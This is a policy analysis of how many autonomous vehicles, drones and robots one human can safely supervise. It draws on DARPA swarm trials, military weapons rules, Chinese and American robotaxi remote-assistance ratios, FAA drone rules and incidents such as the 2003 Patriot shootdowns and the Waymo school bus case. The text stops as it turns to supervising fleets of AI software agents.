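A remote pilot needs a radio link, and an enemy can jam it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) to let groups of existing drones continue a mission with little or no communication. One stated aim was to move from several people per aircraft to one person commanding six or more aircraft.

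In CODE, software on each aircraft shared information with the other aircraft, divided up the tasks and proposed changes to the plan. The mission commander set goals and rules and supervised the group. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, the team flew up to six small Tigershark drones, along with up to 24 simulated ones, against simulated threats. When the testers cut off communications and satellite navigation, the drones continued, using the commander's earlier instructions.

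This showed that a group can adapt without live direction, which matters more in war than a high ratio under good conditions. It left open whether one person could supervise such a group in combat, because the Tigersharks were far slower than the aircraft DARPA had in mind and the threats were scripted. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody is supervising the aircraft, so the one-to-six ratio applies only before then. Any limits on what the aircraft may attack must already be in their instructions.

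### One commander and about a hundred robots

The most detailed field evidence on very wide ratios comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) is a study of the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The robots were small wheeled rovers and multi-rotor drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to find printed markers that stood for people, bombs and intelligence, and respond to some of them by short-range radio.

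One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and could not see the robots directly. The commander did four main things:

- **Start a plan.** The team wrote and rehearsed a mission plan beforehand. The commander loaded it and released each part when conditions were right, for example by sending groups to separate districts.
- **Add tasks.** The commander picked a task, such as surveying a building, and software normally chose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes.
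- **Clear blockages.** Robots that got in each other's way first tried to sort it out themselves. If they failed, the commander could nudge them, stop them or recall them.
- **React to discoveries.** When robots found signs of an important target, the commander sent others to investigate.

In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compared supervising a swarm to a quarterback choosing a play and adjusting it. She called the work a first step and said it did not settle whether such systems were ready.

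#### How the researchers estimated workload

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used thirty-second windows of these measurements to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speaking effort. The researchers added a value for visual effort and combined all five into a workload score out of 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as too little work.

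The twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable scores. Of these, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in overload, or about half an hour in seventeen hours. No score was low enough to count as too little work. Eight of the twelve shifts had some overload, and more than half of the overload scores came from two shifts by the same commander.

One of those shifts was for distinguished visitors, and the team wanted as many of its 91 ready physical robots moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes the commander deployed 74 of them, many more than once, and 16 per cent of the scores were in overload. After most of the visitors left, the figure fell to 5 per cent. The highest score of the whole exercise, 70, came as the commander tried to work out which drones were stuck over the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action.

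The longest overload came the following day, when very little was moving, and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. The radio network had failed, the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander's instructions were not getting through. Half an hour later, the same commander directed more than a hundred simulated vehicles and the scores mostly stayed normal. Simulated vehicles were easier to handle because they could not block one another. Even so, the contrast suggests that diagnosing the failure was harder than directing many machines that responded to commands.

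The commanders' own accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose robots, because it would assign both real and simulated drones, and starting a real one by mistake could have endangered people near the launch area. The commander then had to pick vehicles one at a time and could not think about the wider mission. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders while the displayed positions were at least half a minute old, which the commander described as "flying blind".

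#### What the one-to-hundred figure covers

The evidence from Adams and colleagues supports the claim that a highly trained person can direct about a hundred mostly self-guiding robots for an hour or more, with a manageable workload most of the time. This claim is narrower than the emphatic yes they give to the question in their title.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. On the main days, one person had between 81 and 93 physical robots available, and simulated vehicles brought the total above 100. The largest physical force, 140 robots, had two commanders, who together deployed 110 vehicles. One thought sharing the job reduced the workload, and the other thought coordination increased it.

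The workload scores are also partly indirect. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual component was an average from an earlier model of someone supervising a single aircraft, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter repeatedly failed, and stress raised the estimates of physical effort. The scores followed known changes in the work reasonably well, but the substitutions could have raised or lowered the estimated share of time in overload. More importantly, low workload does not show that the commander noticed what mattered. The study did not plant faults and count how many the commander caught at different swarm sizes.

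The commander did not run the operation alone. Others watched for danger on the ground, changed batteries, restarted the network and told the commander which tasks to order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another division of labour in OFFSET. In that team, the swarm commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm, and the other members were a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, a field officer and support staff. A ratio of one to a hundred includes only the person giving instructions, but an army planning to use a swarm would have to count the others too.

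The robots' task was also easier than combat because software could recognise the printed markers reliably, whereas a real building may contain soldiers, civilians and people whose status is unclear. Adams and colleagues expect recognition errors and live video to add to the workload. Early in the programme, they found live video of little use outdoors because of poor images and weak links, and robots inside buildings were out of contact. A person approving real attacks would need this kind of information.

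### Supply drones in Ukraine

Ukraine uses a wider ratio for a more limited job. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how one operator sends a group of drones to deliver cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones apart. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, which the enemy can jam. The operator sees them all on one screen, switches between them, and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

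Those final minutes of manual control limit how many deliveries one operator can handle. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual control. If the drones arrive three minutes apart, one operator can handle 20 deliveries an hour, with about ten drones on the way at once. A longer flight would allow more drones in the air but no more deliveries per hour. If wind made two drones arrive together, one would have to wait, possibly within range of enemy fire. Staggering takeoffs helps space out the arrivals, much as Nickerson and Skiena proposed for driverless vehicles that reach difficult places on a route.

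The ministry says that one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. It gives no starting figure and does not report how many drones each operator controlled or how many the battalion lost. More drones, better weather or a quieter front could also have raised deliveries, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the wider ratio. The claim still shows that a unit at war finds the system useful enough to keep using.

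### Demonstrations and plans

The United States is looking for software that would let one person direct many kinds of vehicle. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Jamison (2026) explains in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* that the software would coordinate the vehicles according to a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions. The commander would state the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities in ordinary language.

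The contest has increasingly difficult rounds with live tests, and companies that fail a round are eliminated. Executive Gov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the best performers can go straight to contracts for large-scale use. On 19 November 2026 the department said the programme had advanced and that it would publish results when the competition ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). No figures are public yet for how many vehicles one person controlled, or how well. The judges consider whether the software reduces operators' workload, but they would learn more by also counting the errors that operators miss.

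Plans for collaborative combat aircraft, jet drones that accompany crewed fighters, use a ratio of one to two, far lower than one to a hundred. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of about 1,000 drones, two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. He presented it as a budgeting assumption, and it is not a measured limit. The lower ratio seems reasonable because the fighter pilot also has to fly, fight and survive. As in Parasuraman's experiments, those other tasks would probably draw attention away from the automation's failures.

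Humans can do much of the supervision before take-off. In September 2026 the US Navy tested software that converts a human mission plan into instructions for an autonomous aircraft, using a large MQ-20 drone as a stand-in for future designs. AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* explains that the planners set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations. This could leave the pilot fewer decisions in flight if the planners have anticipated what the aircraft will encounter.

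Companies and state media have claimed far wider ratios, but none of the three claims below establishes routine use in combat. In January 2026 Chinese state television said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Such a broadcast shows what an army wants others to believe it can do. Outsiders can't compare the claim with OFFSET without knowing how often the soldier intervened, whether anyone jammed the drones and who else was helping. The American company paper *GURU* also describes teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision, but all the aircraft were simulated. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones.

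The US Army is introducing autonomy more slowly in ordinary cars, vans and trucks on its bases. Five teams began trials at two bases in late 2026. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* reports that people will first drive the vehicles to map approved routes, which avoid airfields and ammunition stores. Each vehicle will then carry a safety driver before any runs without one. The Army can follow this sequence because nobody is attacking the vehicles and a failed trial has minor consequences.

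### Who approves greater autonomy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a supervision ratio or require a person to approve every shot.

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if a person can watch and stop it.

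Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that testing has been realistic and that operators can understand and control the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

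This is a stage gate for authority over targets. An air force could go from one drone per pilot to twenty without passing through it, as long as people still selected the targets. But that ratio might leave each person only a few seconds per target, which would weaken human judgement without changing the weapon's legal category. Reviewers would have to ask both who formally makes the decisions and how many each operator will face at the busiest time.

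Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Air-defence missiles can fall into this group, but their supervision can be weak, as one such system shows.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire interceptors automatically.

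According to Cummings and colleagues, the Patriot system was in a mode that let it act unless an operator vetoed its decision within about 15 seconds. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators had too little training for such a complex system. A British inquiry found that Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working.

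Trained people were nominally supervising one system at a time, far fewer per person than in any swarm, but their supervision could add little. They needed independent grounds to overrule the computer, and most of what they knew came from its screen. They also believed that they might be under attack, so a veto could have got them killed.

A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found that the operators had been trained to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many radars observing so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. If radars make three million observations of friendly aircraft and misjudge one in a million, they will produce about three false threats. The board recommended more involvement and control by the operators.

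A second operator at the same screen would have seen the same wrong information. An independent source of identification, or a rule that kept automatic fire off until missiles were actually arriving in large numbers, would have been a better remedy. Both would have limited the machine's authority in the conditions where it was least reliable.

### Wider and narrower ratios in war

Militaries want wider ratios partly because they lack operators. An army that buys thousands of cheap drones cannot train a crew of two for each, and the Air Force could not fill its existing posts. Wider ratios also keep people out of danger when one operator can do work that would otherwise need several near the front. Jamming is a stronger reason to move away from one pilot per drone, because a pilot cannot control a remotely flown drone once the enemy cuts the link. Whatever the ratio, the drone then needs software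 that can finish a delivery or return home.

An enemy can choose when supervisors are busiest. A power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars at once by accident, but an enemy can deliberately cause the same surge in supervisors' workload by jamming a whole swarm, sending decoys or moving civilian vehicles among its own. It can also look for a flaw that every copy of the software shares. Experience from exercises loses value quickly because the enemy changes tactics in response to whatever worked last month.

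Restoring a narrower ratio is also harder in war. A delivery company can stop its vans beside the road until more supervisors arrive, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and extra staff cannot help if its communications link is down. The first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, addressed part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from picking new targets for themselves when communications fail. Returning to base is another sensible fallback, and drones in OFFSET did so automatically when an opponent put them out of action, but it works less well if the route home passes over air defences.

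Supporters of greater autonomy in weapons reply that keeping people in the decision can also lead to deaths. An operator who needs three minutes for each missile would protect nobody from a salvo. This argument is strong for defending a ship or base against objects that are plainly missiles, but much weaker for attacking people or vehicles in a town, where the software is more likely to be wrong and there is often time to look again.

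The evidence therefore gives armed forces better grounds for assigning more vehicles to each supervisor in transport, surveillance and route planning than in attacks. Losing a supply drone means losing equipment and perhaps delaying a delivery, whereas a wrong strike cannot be reversed. Before a force assigns more aircraft to each person who approves strikes, it should measure how many false targets that person rejects at the proposed pace, with degraded video and an opponent trying to deceive them.

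## Driverless taxis and civil drones

China's Transport Ministry has set a supervision ratio for driverless taxis in national guidelines. American robotaxi companies choose their own ratios and rarely publish them. By default, US aviation rules require one pilot for each small drone, and a company that wants one pilot to fly several at once has to request permission.

### China's one officer for three taxis

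The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set minimum staffing by type of service and level of automation:

| Service | Minimum staff |
|---|---|
| Buses and coaches | A driver or safety officer on board |
| Freight | In principle, a safety officer on board |
| Conditionally or highly automated taxis | One safety officer on board |
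| Fully autonomous taxis | Remote safety officers, at least one for every three taxis |

Remote supervision also needs the city government's approval, and the taxis must stay in designated areas. Local transport authorities may set stricter rules.

The guidelines take their automation levels from a Chinese standard in which a highly automated vehicle drives itself under set conditions, while a fully automated one has no such limits. Read literally, they allow remote supervision only for fully automated taxis, which no company yet operates. In practice, Chinese cities have let highly automated (Level 4) taxis run with no company staff on board.

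A ratio as narrow as one to three makes sense given the officer's duties. The guidelines require officers to know the routes, be able to take control in an emergency and retrain when the software changes. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese company whose remote staff monitor all its working taxis in real time. Stanford CIS reports that a remote driver at the Wuhan support centre of Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go taxi service, can steer, brake and accelerate a car that needs help.

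An officer driving one taxi cannot watch the others. If each taxi needs three minutes of remote driving an hour, an officer with three taxis leaves each one unwatched for six minutes an hour while driving the other two. With ten taxis, this rises to 27 minutes. People in the Coventry study monitored five vehicles well, but when a vehicle needed help, they passed it to a colleague.

Even one officer for every three driverless taxis saves 67 per cent of the labour of driving. Filling one post day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so three ordinary taxis on the road at all hours need nearly 13 drivers, while three driverless taxis need about four officers. The saving would be 90 per cent at one to ten and 97 per cent at one to thirty, so each further increase in taxis per officer saves less than the one before.

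These savings still matter to a company with thousands of cars. Longport quotes Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, one of China's largest robotaxi companies, as saying that fleet size and the remote assistance ratio are the keys to large-scale operation. Pony.ai's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 1,400 robotaxis in March 2026, and *Pony AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) sets a target of more than 3,500 by the end of the year. If 3,500 taxis were on the road at once, they would need 1,167 officers under China's guidelines, compared with 117 at a ratio of one to thirty.

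Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it expected to have one remote assistant for every thirty cars by the end of that year. This forecast is evidence of what the company thinks it can do, not of a looser government rule. An assistant who answers requests may also have a different job from the safety officer in the guidelines. Researchers at Georgetown University who published a translation of the guidelines in October 2025 had found no final version to replace the trial one.

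### How Beijing took the operator out of the car

Beijing moved the safety operator out of the car one seat at a time, starting in Yizhuang, a southern suburb. *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits* (Fan, 2022) reports the first step, and *Beijing grants autonomous driving permits to robotaxis* (Fan, 2022) reports the second. Just Auto describes the tests with an empty car, and Beijing E-Town (2023) describes the start of public rides.

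| Step | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Nobody behind the wheel | 14 cars from two companies |
| November 2022 | No operator in either front seat | Up to 10 cars per company, 60 sq km |
| Next | Tests with nobody in the car and a remote safety officer monitoring | 10 Pony.ai cars, 20 sq km |
| April 2023 | Public rides with remote supervision | 10 cars per company, 60 sq km |

The fleets stayed small while supervision changed, and when the last person left the car, the test area shrank to a third of the size permitted in the previous step. These restrictions limited the harm a mistake could do, but a company with ten cars collects evidence slowly.

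Beijing later allowed robotaxis in more areas and on more types of road. People's Daily's *Robotaxis Get Green Light for Airport Run* (2024) reports permits for driverless service at Daxing Airport. On motorways, robotaxis drove with someone on board before they drove empty. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025) dates Pony.ai's first unmanned tests there to January 2025, almost two years after its taxis began carrying the public around Yizhuang with no operator.

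Larger fleets followed. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride* (2025) reports that another company, WeRide, began fully driverless commercial service in February 2025 and expected to have several hundred robotaxis in the city that year. Beijing Municipal Government's *Autonomous Shuttle Services Debut Within Beijing's Third Ring Road* (2025) reports that in March 2025 paid services reached Beijing South railway station, the first inside the city's Third Ring Road.

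### The stoppage in Wuhan

In March 2026, around 100 Apollo Go taxis suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares the incident to the San Francisco power cut.

With one remote officer for every three taxis, a fleet of 100 would have at least 34 officers. If all the taxis stopped at once and each needed five minutes of remote driving to reach the kerb, an officer's third taxi would wait ten minutes. With forty taxis per officer, the last would wait more than three hours. But having more officers doesn't help if a fault disables the cars or cuts the remote link. The company then needs people on the street who can move the cars by hand.

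The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that China responded to the outage by suspending new permits and that three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* adds that companies could not enlarge their fleets, launch pilots or enter new cities, and that Baidu's service in Wuhan had stopped during the investigation. Reuters could not verify the report.

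Freezing every company's fleet after one company's failure makes sense if the others might share the weakness, and regulators often cannot tell at first whether they do. A freeze also takes effect immediately, whereas assigning fewer vehicles to each remote officer would have required companies to hire and train more officers first.

### Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, gives the clearest figures for an American fleet. The company had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time. That is about one agent to 43 cars, apparently fourteen times as many cars per agent as under China's ratio.

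Comparing Waymo's remote agents with Chinese safety officers is misleading, mainly because their jobs differ. Waymo's agents respond to requests for information sent by the cars but do not monitor them, and the car's software determines whether to use the response. A Chinese safety officer has to be ready to take control.

The 3,000 cars also include those charging, parked or under repair, whereas a safety officer's three taxis would normally be in service. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. At an average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at once, making the ratio on the road about one to 23. The ratio would be one to 34 at an average of 10 miles an hour and one to 17 at 20. At China's ratio of one to three, 1,600 moving cars would need more than 530 officers.

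Not all of the 70 agents are available for routine questions, because they include the team that deals with collisions and the emergency services. The figure of 70 is also an approximation for any time of day, so the number of cars per agent could be much higher on a Friday evening than at four in the morning.

The number of these agents limits how much the cars can depend on them. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend at most about one minute and 46 seconds on the average ride. If each ride involves ten miles of driving, including empty trips, at 15 miles an hour, that is less than 5 per cent of the driving time. The agents therefore can't be secretly driving the cars, though a few seconds of their help can still decide whether a ride is safe.

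### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often people help their vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Their replies describe what the staff can do. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, staff can only give advice, and a truck that gets no answer pulls off the road by itself, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The others differ mostly in how far a person can move a stuck vehicle:

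| Company | Delay in one direction, in milliseconds | Most that remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Advise |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Approve or suggest a path |
| Nuro | 200 | Give limited guidance |
| Tesla | Not given | Drive at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
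| Zoox | At worst 333 | Suggest a path |

In its reply, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo reserves its 2 mph prompt for getting a stopped car off a fast road and had never used it outside training.

The senator's report treats the differences in delay as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels four metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, but a car that has stopped to request help does not move. According to Waymo's reply, the whole exchange takes seconds on average, including the time an agent needs to look and answer. For remote assistance, waiting for a free agent and that agent's decision therefore matters far more than a tenth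 of a second of network delay. Network delay matters a great deal for Tesla's remote driving, but Tesla did not disclose it.

The companies gave reasons for withholding the number of requests. May Mobility argued that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen substantially. It also called its operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential, although it gave its fleet size and the number of agents on duty in the same letter.

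These are good objections to publishing a single number, but companies could publish several. They could report how many requests the cars make per 1,000 miles, how many of those a person answers, how often the answer changes what the car does, and how long cars wait in the busiest hour. Motional's reply shows why a partial figure is not enough. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The cars may have improved greatly, but if total interactions had risen fifteenfold, staff would be handling as many of these obstacles as before.

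Working conditions also vary. May Mobility's staff take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work twelve-hour shifts with breaks. At Zoox, managers track how busy the staff are and reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. The delivery company needed this kind of trigger for its busy hours, and it works without extra staff.

Tesla's operators can connect to a car only when software assigns it to them, after the car or a passenger requests help. This protects passengers' privacy and prevents needless interference, but it also means that no operator would respond if an empty car made an error without requesting help.

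Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate. In his letter, he accepts that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard (Markey, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he was also working on legislation.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

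On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

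*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that six vehicles illegally passed the bus and that there was no crash.

In October 2025 NHTSA had already opened an investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and it thought similar cases had very likely happened before. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, predicts that the NTSB's final report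 will take 12 to 24 months.

All seven companies had told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, and his report reasonably treats the Austin case as evidence against this. A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with what it senses, for example by waiting when a cyclist rides into the path an agent suggested. This safeguard is weakest when the car most needs a person's judgement. In Austin, the car asked for advice because it was unsure what it was seeing, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

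Markey also asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. But the agent in the Austin case was in Novi, Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented this error. The preliminary account does not establish why the agent was wrong. Overwork is one possibility, which investigators could check using records of how many requests the agent was handling.

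Rare errors add up in a large fleet. If each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides produced one question for an agent, and agents got one in 10,000 wrong, there would be 40 wrong answers a week. Most might cause nothing worse than a delay, so a company should concentrate on questions where one answer is much more dangerous than the other. A car could stay behind a possible school bus until it leaves, or until two agents agree that it is safe to go. However, two agents looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake, and each extra check takes staff time. If 2 per cent of requests needed a second agent, the workload would rise by about 2 per cent, a small increase for added safety around school buses.

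### California's permits

California grants vehicles independence from human drivers through a series of permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without a driver, and one for deployment, which lets a company offer its vehicles to the public. Companies that carry passengers also need permits from the California Public Utilities Commission.

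The DMV has required companies testing driverless vehicles to certify that the vehicle can drive itself in its intended area. They must also maintain a communication link with a remote operator, train those operators, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicle. The DMV also reviews remote assistants based in California before adding them to a permit, according to Nuro, which received the state's first deployment permit in 2020. These requirements cover the operators' training and equipment but set no supervision ratio.

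In April 2025 the DMV proposed minimum test distances. A company would need 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before applying to test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before applying for deployment. For heavy trucks the figure was 500,000 miles.

Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. Under the formula in Kalra and Paddock's report, that distance without a failure would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, of no more than one failure in about 16,700 miles. This is enough to exclude a car that makes frequent mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, which are much rarer.

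A higher threshold would give better evidence but would favour companies that already have large fleets. A new company with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 50 days to reach 50,000 miles and nearly three years to reach a million. The proposed distance is therefore more useful as a condition for entering the next stage with a few cars than as a reason to allow a large fleet. The state could tie fleet size to distance driven, as Bishop and colleagues' method would suggest.

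Regulators can withdraw permission for driverless operation much faster than they grant it. In October 2023 the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Regulators that rely on companies' own evidence have to punish false evidence severely, because they can seldom observe failures themselves.

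### Civil drones in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits each pilot to one small drone at a time under its Part 107 rules, unless it grants a waiver. Applicants must explain how one person can fly several aircraft safely, and the FAA can attach conditions. Drone light show companies use these waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft with one pilot in charge. Their drones follow prepared routes over a closed area, so the pilot rarely has to make decisions about individual aircraft.

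A delivery drone has to cross streets and gardens and usually flies out of its pilot's sight. The FAA cannot waive Part 107's requirement to keep the drone in sight if a company carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline have therefore obtained air carrier certificates, along with exemptions from rules meant for aircraft with pilots on board. Outside the one-to-one rule, the ratio can reach one person for 24 drones, as in Zipline's operation.

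How many drones one person can supervise depends on what the drones can do without help. Suppose a medical helicopter needs to cross the delivery area while one person has 24 drones in the air. If the person needs 30 seconds to redirect each drone, the last one gets its instruction after 12 minutes, by which time the helicopter may have landed. If the person can close the area with one command and every drone then leaves or lands by itself, the number of drones hardly matters. Unlike a van, a drone cannot wait indefinitely for instructions, because it will run out of power.

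In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Much of the responsibility would pass from an individual pilot to the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The drones would mostly fly themselves, without manual steering.

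Under the proposal, a permit would cover smaller or less risky operations, and for deliveries would allow up to 100 active drones. Larger operations would need a certificate and closer FAA oversight. The cap limits the damage from a fault shared across the fleet, but it does not set a supervision ratio, so a company with 100 drones might have ten coordinators or two. A final rule may differ.

### Fixed ratios and ratios that companies must justify

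A fixed ratio is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the officers in a control room and compare the number with the taxis on the road. A company cannot use an optimistic safety case to exceed the limit, and spare staff are available when many cars need help at once. These are strong advantages while a technology is new and regulators have little evidence of their own.

But a fixed ratio of officers to cars ignores how well the cars drive. Under a limit of one officer to three cars, a company whose cars need help once a day must employ as many officers as one whose cars need it every ten minutes, so the rule doesn't reward better driving. The limit may also allow too many cars per officer in bad weather, when two cars out of three need help. A company could also meet it by hiring poorly trained officers.

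Performance-based rules avoid these faults by setting a required result and leaving the company to prove it can achieve it. China is adding such a rule for vehicles. From July 2027, Level 3 and Level 4 systems must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists a review of the maker's safety case and confirmatory tests among the checks. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* reports that the standard covers robotaxis.

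A car could meet that standard on ordinary days and still leave its control room overwhelmed during a power cut. A performance rule for supervision would need its own test, such as the time a company takes to help every car that has stopped in traffic. The widest acceptable ratio would then be

vehicles per person = time allowed ÷ (handling time × share of vehicles that need help)

If all the cars need help, each takes one minute and the regulator allows ten minutes in total, one person can supervise ten cars. If half the cars can reach the kerb by themselves, one person can supervise twenty, and halving the handling time as well would raise that to forty. The company can therefore qualify for a wider ratio by improving its cars or its control room, and an unannounced drill can test its figures. This test covers only requests for help, so a company would still need separate evidence about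 silent failures, in which a car does not ask for help.

The main weakness of performance rules is that most of the evidence comes from the companies being regulated. Seven American companies refused to give a senator the most basic figure about their remote staff, and a regulator without that figure could not judge whether any ratio was safe. Companies can have good commercial reasons not to publish such figures, but those reasons do not justify withholding them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

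The FAA's approach to small drones combines the two kinds of rule. The default is one drone per pilot, and anyone who wants a higher ratio has to justify it for a particular operation. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the most information. The process is slow when every applicant needs an individual decision, and it favours large companies that can afford the paperwork. Publishing the evidence that earlier applicants used would help smaller companies.

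For driverless taxis, a fixed maximum number of cars per supervisor, with a defined way to exceed it, seems better than either rule alone. A cautious maximum gives up little of the labour saving, because most of it is reached by ten cars per supervisor. Going from ten to forty would save only another 7.5 per cent of the original driving labour, and would make a general stoppage last four times as long unless the company also reduced the help each car needs. The regulator should set separate maximums for monitoring and for answering requests, and count only vehicles on the road.

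## Fleets of AI software agents

Software agents are much harder to count than taxis on a road or officers in a control room, because a programmer can start a dozen in a minute, each can start others to do parts of its task, and all of them may be gone an hour later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic is an American AI company whose model, Claude, powers a programming agent called Claude Code.

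Suppose the delivery company uses agents to maintain the software that plans its vans' routes. One engineer supervises a hundred agents that summarise error reports. Another supervises a single agent that can change the live routing program for all 60 vans. That single agent is more dangerous than any of the hundred, even though the first engineer has a far wider supervision ratio.

### Why agents per person says little

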